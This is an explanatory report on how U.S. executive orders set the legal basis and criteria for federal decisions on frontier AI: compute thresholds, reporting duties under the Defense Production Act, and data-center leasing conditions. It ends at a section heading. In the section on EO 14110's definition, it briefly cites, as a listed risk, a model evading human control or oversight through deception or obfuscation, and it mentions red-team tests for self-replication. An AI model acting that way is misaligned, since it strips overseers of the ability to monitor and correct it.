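# How executive orders set the criteria for government decisions on frontier AI development and security

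## What an executive order can decide, and the parts of a decision rule

An executive order is a written instruction from the U.S. president to executive branch departments and agencies. Since 2023, presidents have used executive orders to direct how agencies deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The orders name the officials who examine a model, the steps they follow and, sometimes, the standard they apply. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of these models, and a president cannot instruct a company the way he instructs a cabinet secretary. What an order can decide about a model therefore depends on general law about executive orders, most of it much older than AI.

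### Where an order gets its force

The US Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Lawyers still accept the practice, which goes back to George Washington, who asked his department heads for a clear account of their affairs. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from the Congressional Research Service, an order has legal effect only if it draws on a power that the president has under the Constitution or that Congress has delegated to him. The constitutional powers matter mostly in military and foreign affairs. For example, Harry Truman relied on his position as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948. Orders on domestic matters usually need a statute.

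In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court struck the order down in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised it. Courts now mostly follow the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. The president's power is greatest where Congress has authorised the act and weakest where the act goes against Congress's will. The middle category is a "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. Without a statute behind it, an order forbidding companies to release any new model without a federal licence would fall in this middle category at best.

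An executive order binds agencies because the president heads the executive branch and its officials carry out his lawful instructions. The president writes it in the first person to those officials, as the American Bar Association explains in *What Is an Executive Order?*. He does not address it to companies. EO 14434 of September 2026, which tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence", binds only agencies. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised its clients in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI. Some orders do restrict private conduct, but they rely on powers granted by statute. For example, George H. W. Bush used a 1977 act on economic emergencies to ban financial transactions with Iraq by executive order in 1990, a case cited in the Conference Board's *Types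 of Presidential Actions*.

### Five routes to a private developer

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts needed for national defense and fill them before other work. It also provides for loans, purchases and voluntary agreements with industry (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Joe Biden's 2023 order, EO 14110, invoked the act to require developers to report on their most powerful models.

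Export-control law, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The controls can also cover releasing technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, which matters to developers with foreign staff and customers.

Federal purchasing gives the president influence over any company that wants to sell to the government. Presidents have used orders to set a minimum wage for contractors and to require notices about union membership. But the power has limits, and in 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike.

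A president can direct departments to lease federal land, on stated conditions, to companies that need sites for data centers. Congress sets the limits of this power. In 1915 the Supreme Court accepted presidents' long practice of reserving public land without a statute, and Congress later replaced that implied power with a narrower, express one.

The last route is voluntary agreement, in which agencies offer developers terms they may refuse. Donald Trump chose this route in EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of June 2, 2026. The order expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. Refusing may still disadvantage a developer in the long run. Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that voluntary commitments can come to shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

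An executive order can rely on a statute only while the statute is in force, and most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived them in November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). During the gap, agencies could not award new contracts with priority status, though they could arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones, as the law firm Haynes Boone wrote in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), proposed moving the next expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap act that runs to December 11, as Mondaq reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's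 TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

### What the closing clauses do

Most modern orders end with nearly the same paragraphs, and those in EO 14409 are typical. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and within the money Congress has appropriated. The order leaves intact the authority that statutes give an agency or its head. Under another clause, the order creates no right or benefit that a party could enforce against the government in court.

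The wording about applicable law means that officials must follow a statute when it conflicts with the order. The wording about money reflects Congress's control of spending, since an order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has provided. An order may therefore fail to produce the result it announces. In his first week in office, Barack Obama issued an executive order that his administration called the first step toward closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but the facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service published *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

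The denial of enforceable rights matters more to a developer. Suppose an order gives an agency 30 days to examine a model and the agency takes 90. The developer cannot sue under the order, because the order gave it no right to enforce the deadline. It can still sue if the agency has violated a statute or the Constitution, and challengers usually sue on those grounds.

The government also cannot easily save an order that exceeds the president's authority by promising to apply it narrowly. In 2017 Trump directed agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The attorney general then issued a memorandum that interpreted the order more narrowly. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to defer to the memorandum, partly because it did not fit the order's text, and held the order unconstitutional because Congress alone controls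 such spending.

### Order, statute and agency rule

A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Within constitutional limits, it can bind anyone under US jurisdiction, set penalties and create rights that people can enforce in court. It stays in force until Congress changes it or it expires.

An agency rule fills in the details of a statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes written comments from the public, and explains its final version. A valid rule binds companies as law. A court can set it aside if the agency skipped the required steps, went beyond the statute, or didn't give adequate reasons. To withdraw a rule, the agency generally has to go through notice and comment again.

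An executive order needs no vote or public comment. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the White House budget office reviews a draft and collects the views of other agencies, and the attorney general checks its form and legality. Presidents have issued important orders without following this procedure, and skipping it has no legal consequence. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own actions, so opponents of an order have generally waited for an agency to act on it and then sued the agency. *Reviewing Presidential Orders*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, finds that courts have a robust body of law for judging agency action but no coherent framework for judging presidential orders.

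A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a successor can revoke it quickly too. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush brought the policy back in 2001, and Obama reversed it again in 2009. Trump revoked EO 14110 on the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Congress can make an order's terms last by writing them into law, as it did with sanctions against Russia. It can also cancel an order that rests on delegated power, or refuse to fund it, but a president who supports the order can veto the bill. Richards cites one estimate that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

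### Six questions about any decision

An order may specify the responsible official and the deadline but be vague about everything else. Readers can use six questions to identify which parts of a decision the drafters fixed and which they left open.

1. Who decides? The answer may be one official, several who must agree, or the president. A duty to consult others does not usually give them a veto.
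2. What triggers the decision? A trigger is the fact that brings a model, company or project under the rule, such as the size of a training run or a request from the developer.
3. On what evidence? Officials may rely on the developer's own records, on tests that the government runs, or on secret intelligence that the developer never sees.
4. By when? A deadline means little unless the rule also settles what happens when an official misses it.
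5. With what result? The official might clear a model, delay it, attach conditions, or merely attach a label that other rules pick up.
6. Subject to what review? A developer may be able to appeal within the agency, go to court, or do neither.

Clear answers to all six questions can still leave out the substantive test, which is the standard that the facts must meet for the decision to go one way or the other. This is what a developer most wants to know. EO 14409 contains a small example in its instructions on government computers. The order specifies who acts and when, giving the secretary of war 30 days to prioritise the cyber defense of his department's systems, but it describes what he must achieve only as "appropriate and expeditious action consistent with the purpose of this order".

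### Four kinds of test

To illustrate the differences, suppose Congress has allowed the commerce secretary to delay the release of an AI model by 60 days, and an executive order governs how she uses this power. A developer notifies her that it will release a model, Heron, on March 1. She must decide by February 15 whether to delay it, using test results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, and the developer's own records. The developer may challenge her decision in court. Training Heron took 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and in CAISI's tests it completed 22 of 40 simulated break-ins into computer networks.

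Suppose the order tells her to delay any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. This is a measured quantity, and Heron's training took twice that many. The developer could have worked out before training began that the rule would apply, and a judge could check this from the records. But the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. A model below the threshold, trained with better methods, might break into more networks than Heron and still be released on time. EO 14110 used training compute, the count of such operations, to trigger its reporting duties.

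If the order instead requires her to delay any model that completes more than half of the break-ins, its criterion is a tested capability. Heron scored 55 percent, so she delays it again. This test measures the danger more directly, but the score depends on how CAISI ran the exercise. If the testers had allowed one attempt at each task instead of five, Heron might have completed only 16 and avoided the delay. Whoever chooses the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts therefore has a large influence on the outcome. EO 14409 relies on a capability test whose benchmarking process is classified.

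The order might also make the decision depend on whether release would be consistent with a stated policy, such as "promoting AI innovation and security". A secretary worried about criminals would point to the 22 break-ins. Another might answer that the same skill helps defenders find weak points first, and that a delay would hold back a useful product. Both could write honest memorandums without misreading the order. The policy excludes some reasons, such as a wish to help a rival company, but it does not specify how to weigh the others.

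With open discretion, she may delay Heron whenever she finds it appropriate. The test results may influence her, but no result requires her to delay Heron or let it proceed. Such wording helps when a technology changes faster than drafters can revise their numbers, but it leaves a court little to check. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the president's restrictions under a statute that lets him suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he finds that their entry "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States". The Court declined to examine his reasons closely. That case concerned immigration and national security, and Richards cautions that judges may defer less on purely domestic questions.

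Real rules often combine these tests. The Defense Production Act uses a measured quantity when it requires notice to Congress before loans totaling more than $50 million. It leaves its power over contracts to the president's discretion, letting him use it when he "deems necessary or appropriate". To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce and critical and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. The president makes such findings himself, even though they look factual. On October 22, 2026, Trump determined, under the part of the act that offers financial incentives, that oil production and refining were essential to national defense. In his memorandum, he attributed inadequate supply to limited financing, long lead times and permitting delays (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act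 for oil production, refining*, 2026). A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would confine the power over contracts to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, with the president or his health secretary still making the declarations.

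## How the 2023 Biden order used training compute as its trigger

EO 14110, which Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, runs to nearly 20,000 words and covers subjects from hiring to health care. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Neil Chilson (2024) counted 136 reports, rules, guidance documents and other products that the order required from agencies. Its requirements for developers of frontier models, in section 4.2, take up about one page of the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They oblige companies to report to the Commerce Department, but they set no standard for judging the reports and give no official the power to delay or forbid a model. The order identifies which companies must report in two ways, with a written definition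 and with a set of numerical thresholds.

### The definition in words

The duty concerns "dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) defines. Such a model learns from broad data rather than one narrow collection, such as chest X-rays. It generally uses self-supervision, meaning it learns from raw material without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text. It has at least "tens of billions" of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. Most large chatbots have these features, whether or not they are dangerous.

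The rest of the definition is about danger. The model must show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets.
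- It permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as" introduce the list, so another serious risk could also qualify.

A model also meets the definition if someone could easily modify it to perform these tasks, and safeguards against misuse do not exempt it. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes remove the refusals with a little further training, so the definition covers what the underlying model can do.

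The key words here ("high", "serious", "substantially", "easily") have no figures attached. Suppose novices with a search engine complete 20 percent of the steps in a hazardous laboratory procedure, and novices with a new model complete 30 percent. One official could say the model substantially lowers the barrier, another could call the difference marginal, and the order would not settle who was right. A developer also can't run this kind of comparison until it has a model to test.

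### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. Because of the word "potential", a company could be required to report without having found anything dangerous.

The reports had to cover current and planned training, including physical and digital protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers. Companies also had to state who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how the weights were protected. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so their security matters about as much as the model's behavior.

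Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance existed, companies had to describe results only if they had run tests on any of four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

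Owners of very large computing clusters had less to report, namely each cluster's existence, location, and computing power.

### The numbers that stood in for the definition

The order told the commerce secretary to translate all this into "technical conditions", after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until she did so, the reporting duty applied to:

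- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The model triggers do not mention weapons, hacking, deception or the other elements of the definition in section 3(k). A biological model with only a few billion parameters and no use outside genetics would not meet that definition, but its developer would still have to report if training used more than 10²³ operations. Under the interim conditions, the developer of a general model that could break into power stations would not have to report if training had stopped at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, even though the model would fit section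 3(k).

The order also used the 10²⁶ figure in its provisions on cloud companies. It told Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. Until Commerce defined which models those were, a model counted as having such potential if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster of the size just described. The cloud provisions therefore treated the figure as legal proof of a dangerous potential, whereas in the company reports, exceeding it meant only that the government wanted information.

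### Working out whether a model crosses the line

Engineers have a rule of thumb for the compute that a language model needs. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. When the model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in about one such step, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The total is then roughly

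compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the general threshold. Training the same model on two trillion more tokens would exceed the threshold.

| Hypothetical model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
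| General | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| General | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Biological | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.05 × 10²³ | Yes |

The two models, each with a trillion parameters, would probably be hard to tell apart in use. Any numerical threshold separates similar models near the cutoff, and a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could stop training a little early.

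Training compute also depends on a model's design. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion per token would need only about 10²⁵ operations to train on the same 17 trillion tokens, a tenth of the threshold, even though it easily meets the parameter count in section 3(k).

At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the order's threshold performs 10²⁰ operations per second and would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training never runs at full speed, and at 40 percent the same run would take 29 days. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, gives the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip as 1,979 trillion operations per second, so such a cluster would need about 50,000 chips. That speed appears to assume sparsity, a shortcut in which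 the chip skips some calculations. Without it, the cluster would need about twice as many chips. A smaller cluster can still train a model above the 10²⁶ line if it runs longer, so a company can cross the model threshold without crossing the cluster threshold.

### Why regulators chose compute

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use, because it must reserve and pay for the chips. The government can therefore learn about the model in time to ask questions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which argues for compute-based rules, treats this as a central advantage because a threshold can trigger an audit or risk assessment before the run starts. It adds that only a few companies can afford frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold exempts the rest of the industry.

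In September 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the order's model or cluster thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below its lowest computational threshold.

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler preferred training compute to parameter count, a simpler measure that regulators could have used instead, because outsiders can monitor compute more easily, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). That paper also cites their work for the view that a compute threshold is an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says compute thresholds appear in law mainly because they easily, though imperfectly, pick out systems for a closer look.

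### What a count of operations misses

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites better data, optimization techniques and new model architectures. If such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of skill, the developer of the 17-trillion-token model in the table could match it with about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have to report the new model. One remedy is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts the count for gains in efficiency. But someone would have to estimate those gains, and the threshold would lose much of the simplicity that made it appealing.

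According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, developers move from runs of 10²⁵ operations to runs of 10²⁶ in about 20 months, and a threshold that almost nobody reached in 2024 soon covers many ordinary products. Gains in efficiency don't offset this growth, because they keep dangerous models under the threshold while growth brings harmless ones over it. The order required the secretary of commerce to update the conditions regularly, but this would have worked only if the department revised them as fast as the industry changed.

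People also disagree about which operations count. After the main training run, developers improve a model with further rounds of training, such as rewarding it for good answers. If the 15-trillion-token model in the table went through another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of this kind, its total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶. Its developer would then have to report only if the regulator added the two stages together, and the interim trigger does not specify whether to do so. Compute used after training is a harder problem, because a finished model often gives better answers if it works on each question for longer, and a count of training operations does not measure this improvement. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds, including the European Union's line at 10²⁵, and finds that none imposes a duty based on this later use of compute.

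*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the US nor the European regime had an independent technical way to check whether companies reported their compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run. A company could also try to avoid a threshold by splitting training across organizations that report separately, or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

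The most basic objection is that 10²⁶ does not match any known point at which models become dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* placed it above the early-2025 frontier, where new abilities are hard to predict, and warned that models at 10²⁵ might already have dangerous ones. Its most cautious threshold was 10²⁴, though that might burden developers needlessly.

These objections would be very damaging to a rule that banned every model above 10²⁶. They are less damaging to a reporting duty, because a harmless model over the line only means some paperwork for its developer. The more serious problem is a dangerous model below the line, which the government hears nothing about. Several of the critics hold views close to the defenders'. *Beyond Training* calls compute thresholds "a useful pre-screen", and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* would use them as a first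 metric to find models that need further evaluation. EO 14110 used compute as a pre-screen and required developers to report test results, but it set no standard for the evaluation that was supposed to follow. California later adopted the same 10²⁶ figure in state law.

### From one survey to quarterly reports

On January 26, 2024, two days before the Commerce Department's 90-day deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, the bureau proposed making the reporting regular in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

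Under the proposal, a company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations within the next six months would notify the bureau by email. Notices would be due each quarter, so the one due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order and any others it chose to add. The company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. After its last notice, the company would have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report.

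The bureau also revised the triggers. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the convention behind the factor of six in the estimate above. Counting them as one would have halved every total in the table and left both trillion-parameter models below the threshold. The bureau defined training to include later stages such as learning from human feedback. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, so an owner could no longer avoid the duty by splitting them between two well-connected buildings. It would cover biological models in a separate survey.

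The general threshold stayed at 10²⁶ and applied to "any AI model training run". Commerce copied the definition of a dual-use foundation model into the rule almost word for word, but a company did not have to decide whether its model met that definition before sending the first notice. The compute threshold triggered that notice, and the questions about danger came afterwards.

Charlie Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought the rule important despite its modest demands. Leading companies already shared some safety information voluntarily, but the rule would let the bureau decide what they shared and when, enforced by civil and criminal penalties. The companies did not object in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked the bureau to collect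 only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Commerce estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total across all new respondents. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, considered the requirements burdensome and called on Commerce to withdraw the rule.

### Whether the Defense Production Act supported the duty

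Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act as the basis for these reports but did not name a provision. Commerce later relied on section 705, which lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the act.

Twenty state attorneys general objected well before the proposed rule, in a February 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, they argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology.

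Chilson gave Congress a fuller version the following month. He argued that the act exists to increase production for defense, whereas Biden was using it to collect confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. Agencies had mostly used section 705 to study whether an industry could supply what the country needed, as a step toward paying for more capacity. New duties on AI developers, he said, would if anything discourage production. He added that Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and that a president could not preempt it with a general reference to an old statute. Finally, he argued that the act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, since the United States led the world in AI and the order's "ongoing" duties had no end date. Chilson accepted that the order was legally sound where it dealt with the government's own use of AI.

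Commerce said in its proposed rule that the armed forces' suppliers already put AI into aircraft, missile launchers, radar and cybersecurity software. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies were building the strongest models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also needed warning of what hostile groups might do with the models, so that it could judge whether to invest in defenses.

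Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the critics had a weak legal case. He conceded that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys that ended in a report, and that continuous collection was new. But the act doesn't forbid continuous surveys, and Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. The bureau had also surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

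The wording of section 705 supports Bullock. The provision does not require an emergency, and it largely lets the president decide whether information is needed. Chilson's point about purpose is harder to dismiss, because the information must still help administer this particular act. Reports on how many companies are building large models, and how reliable those models are, easily meet that requirement. Test results on whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen meet it only under Commerce's less direct argument about preparing the defense industry for hostile uses. Objections to this power also long predate the AI dispute. When George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

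Biden left the order in place and no developer sued, so no court ruled on its use of the Defense Production Act before his term ended. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that Biden used only the act's power to gather information, which is far milder than its power to compel companies to accept contracts. He thinks the precedent still makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

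### Revocation and the test in EO 14179

Commerce had not finalized the reporting rule when Donald Trump returned to office. On January 20, 2025, he signed EO 14148, which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including EO 14110. The revocation removed the interim thresholds and the president's instruction to collect the reports. It did not change section 705, so a later president could order similar reports as long as Congress keeps that provision in force.

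Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Trump addressed those actions three days later in EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review all actions taken under the Biden order and identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and within the law, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

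The policy, a single sentence, commits the United States to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The test is consistency with that policy, and the words "may be" set a low bar because a reviewer need only think a conflict is possible.

EO 14179 named its goals directly but gave no way to measure an action against them, so reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about Commerce's proposed reporting rule. One could argue for dropping it because the thousands of hours of paperwork were an obstacle to dominance. Another could argue for keeping it because it concerned at most 15 wealthy companies and served national security by letting the government know whether the models its armed forces relied on were secure. EO 14110 used a compute threshold that any engineer could check, but that number was only loosely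 connected with danger.

The clearest change was to two memoranda from the White House budget office, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their purchases of it. EO 14179 specifically named both and gave the office 60 days to revise them as necessary. In April 2025 the office replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22. Because these memoranda govern agencies, replacing them did not change what developers had to report. The review's wider effect is difficult to trace because the order did not require the three advisers to publish a list of the actions they identified.

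Commerce also abandoned another Biden-era threshold in 2025, which was part of an export rule it had issued that January. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, describes the rule as controlling exports of AI chips and models, with an adjustable compute threshold for the models. On May 13, 2025, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The export rule was based on export-control law, not EO 14110, so the decision not to enforce it is not evidence of what the review under EO 14179 achieved.

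## Criteria for building AI data centers on federal land in 2025

President Biden's EO 14141, of January 14, 2025, offered companies leases on federal land for large data centers. In return, they had to protect their models from theft and let the government help evaluate them. Donald Trump left the order in force six days later, when he revoked EO 14110, an earlier Biden order on frontier AI, on his first day back in office. On July 23, 2025, he replaced EO 14141 with EO 14318, which also opens federal land and speeds up permits but drops those conditions.

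### From site to lease under EO 14141

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), President Biden's executive order, concerns "frontier AI data centers", which it defines as those that can produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art in performance or training compute. The definition has no numerical threshold that could go out of date, so officials have to judge what the state of the art is and how close a model must come to it.

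The order gave most of the work to the secretaries of defense and energy, on a tight schedule:

- By February 28, each secretary would identify at least three sites, if possible. They would favor places with ten listed features, such as nearby high-voltage lines and little risk to endangered species. Each would then determine whether the law allowed a lease there.
- By March 31, they would invite proposals, and bidding would close within 30 days.
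- By June 30, they would announce the winners and set out the terms on which winners could apply for leases.
- The leases would set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

To choose among bidders, the secretaries had to consider sixteen criteria, including financing, security measures, labor standards, staff skills and the effect on competition. The order set no weights or minimum scores for them. A criterion counted only to the extent that the secretaries agreed it promoted national defense, national security or the public interest. The last criterion let them add other considerations of the same kind.

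The lease terms required a tenant to secure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The tenant also had to pay fair market rent and cover the costs of environmental reviews, transmission lines and eventual demolition.

### The security conditions

Leases had to require tenants to follow federal cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards to protect everything developed, used or stored at the site, including model weights. The order left the choice of standards to the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. This choice mattered because the order did not specify which attackers a tenant had to withstand, and keeping weights from a foreign intelligence service takes far more effort than keeping them from a criminal gang.

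Applicants also had to submit a security plan with rules on who could enter the site and handle materials. The defense secretary had a year to issue regulations on protecting computing hardware at Defense Department sites, with penalties for violations. The energy secretary would impose substantially the same rules on Energy Department land.

The owner or operator of a frontier data center had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to collaborate on research and evaluations. These would assess the national-security and other significant risks of models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". Because this included models only run at the site, a model trained in a private data center in Texas would be covered if the company used a federal site to serve it to customers.

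Tenants also had to help with recurring assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. They had to offer the government access to those models for national-security uses at no more than market rates. They had to report on their investors where this helped officials judge security risks, and limit the role of anyone the secretaries objected to on security grounds.

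These conditions went further than EO 14110, which required companies to report the results of their own tests. But neither order specified what should happen after a bad result. EO 14141 did not require the tenant to stop training, delay release or add safeguards, nor did it require the secretary to end the lease. A department could have written such requirements into its leases, but the Energy Department had not yet invited bids when Trump revoked the order.

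### What counts as a qualifying project under EO 14318

Trump's order takes up four pages in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electric load for AI work, including training models and running finished ones. A "Covered Component Project" builds or manufactures things that such data centers depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines and chips. Either becomes a "Qualifying Project" by meeting any one of four tests:

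- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the commerce secretary.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
- It "protects national security".
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The $500 million spending test rarely affects whether a data center qualifies, because a facility must need more than 100 megawatts to count as a Data Center Project and so will nearly always pass the load test. The spending test matters for component projects, such as a transformer factory that costs $600 million but draws only 20 megawatts.

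The definition also excludes small facilities, however important they are. An 80-megawatt data center for classified military work is not a Data Center Project, so on its own it cannot qualify even under the national-security test. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a fact sheet issued the same day as the order, describes the category more loosely, including "other data center or related infrastructure projects" that a secretary selects. Under the order, a secretary can designate only projects that already meet one of its two definitions.

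The national-security test does not specify who applies it or what evidence they should examine. It could require that a facility be well guarded, or merely that it add to the country's computing capacity. A secretary has open discretion over which facilities to designate.

Qualifying projects may receive loans, grants or tax incentives, and they get faster permits on both private and federal land. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, but agencies can exclude categories of action that normally have no significant effect from detailed study. EO 14318 directs agencies to find and create such exclusions for qualifying projects. Under the order, federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost is presumed not to give the government enough control for the act to apply.

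The order requires the interior and energy departments to offer "appropriate authorizations" at sites they identify, after consulting industry. They must also consult the Commerce Department about which sponsors should receive the authorizations, but the order lists no criteria for choosing them. The defense secretary may lease land on military bases through a competitive process, "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping the base and its personnel safe, and does not cover the security of a tenant's AI models.

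A one-sentence section revoked EO 14141 and ended the president's instructions on model weights, model evaluations, investors, government access, hardware, clean power and labor. The departments kept their statutory powers over leases, so they could still impose any of these conditions.

### One project under both orders

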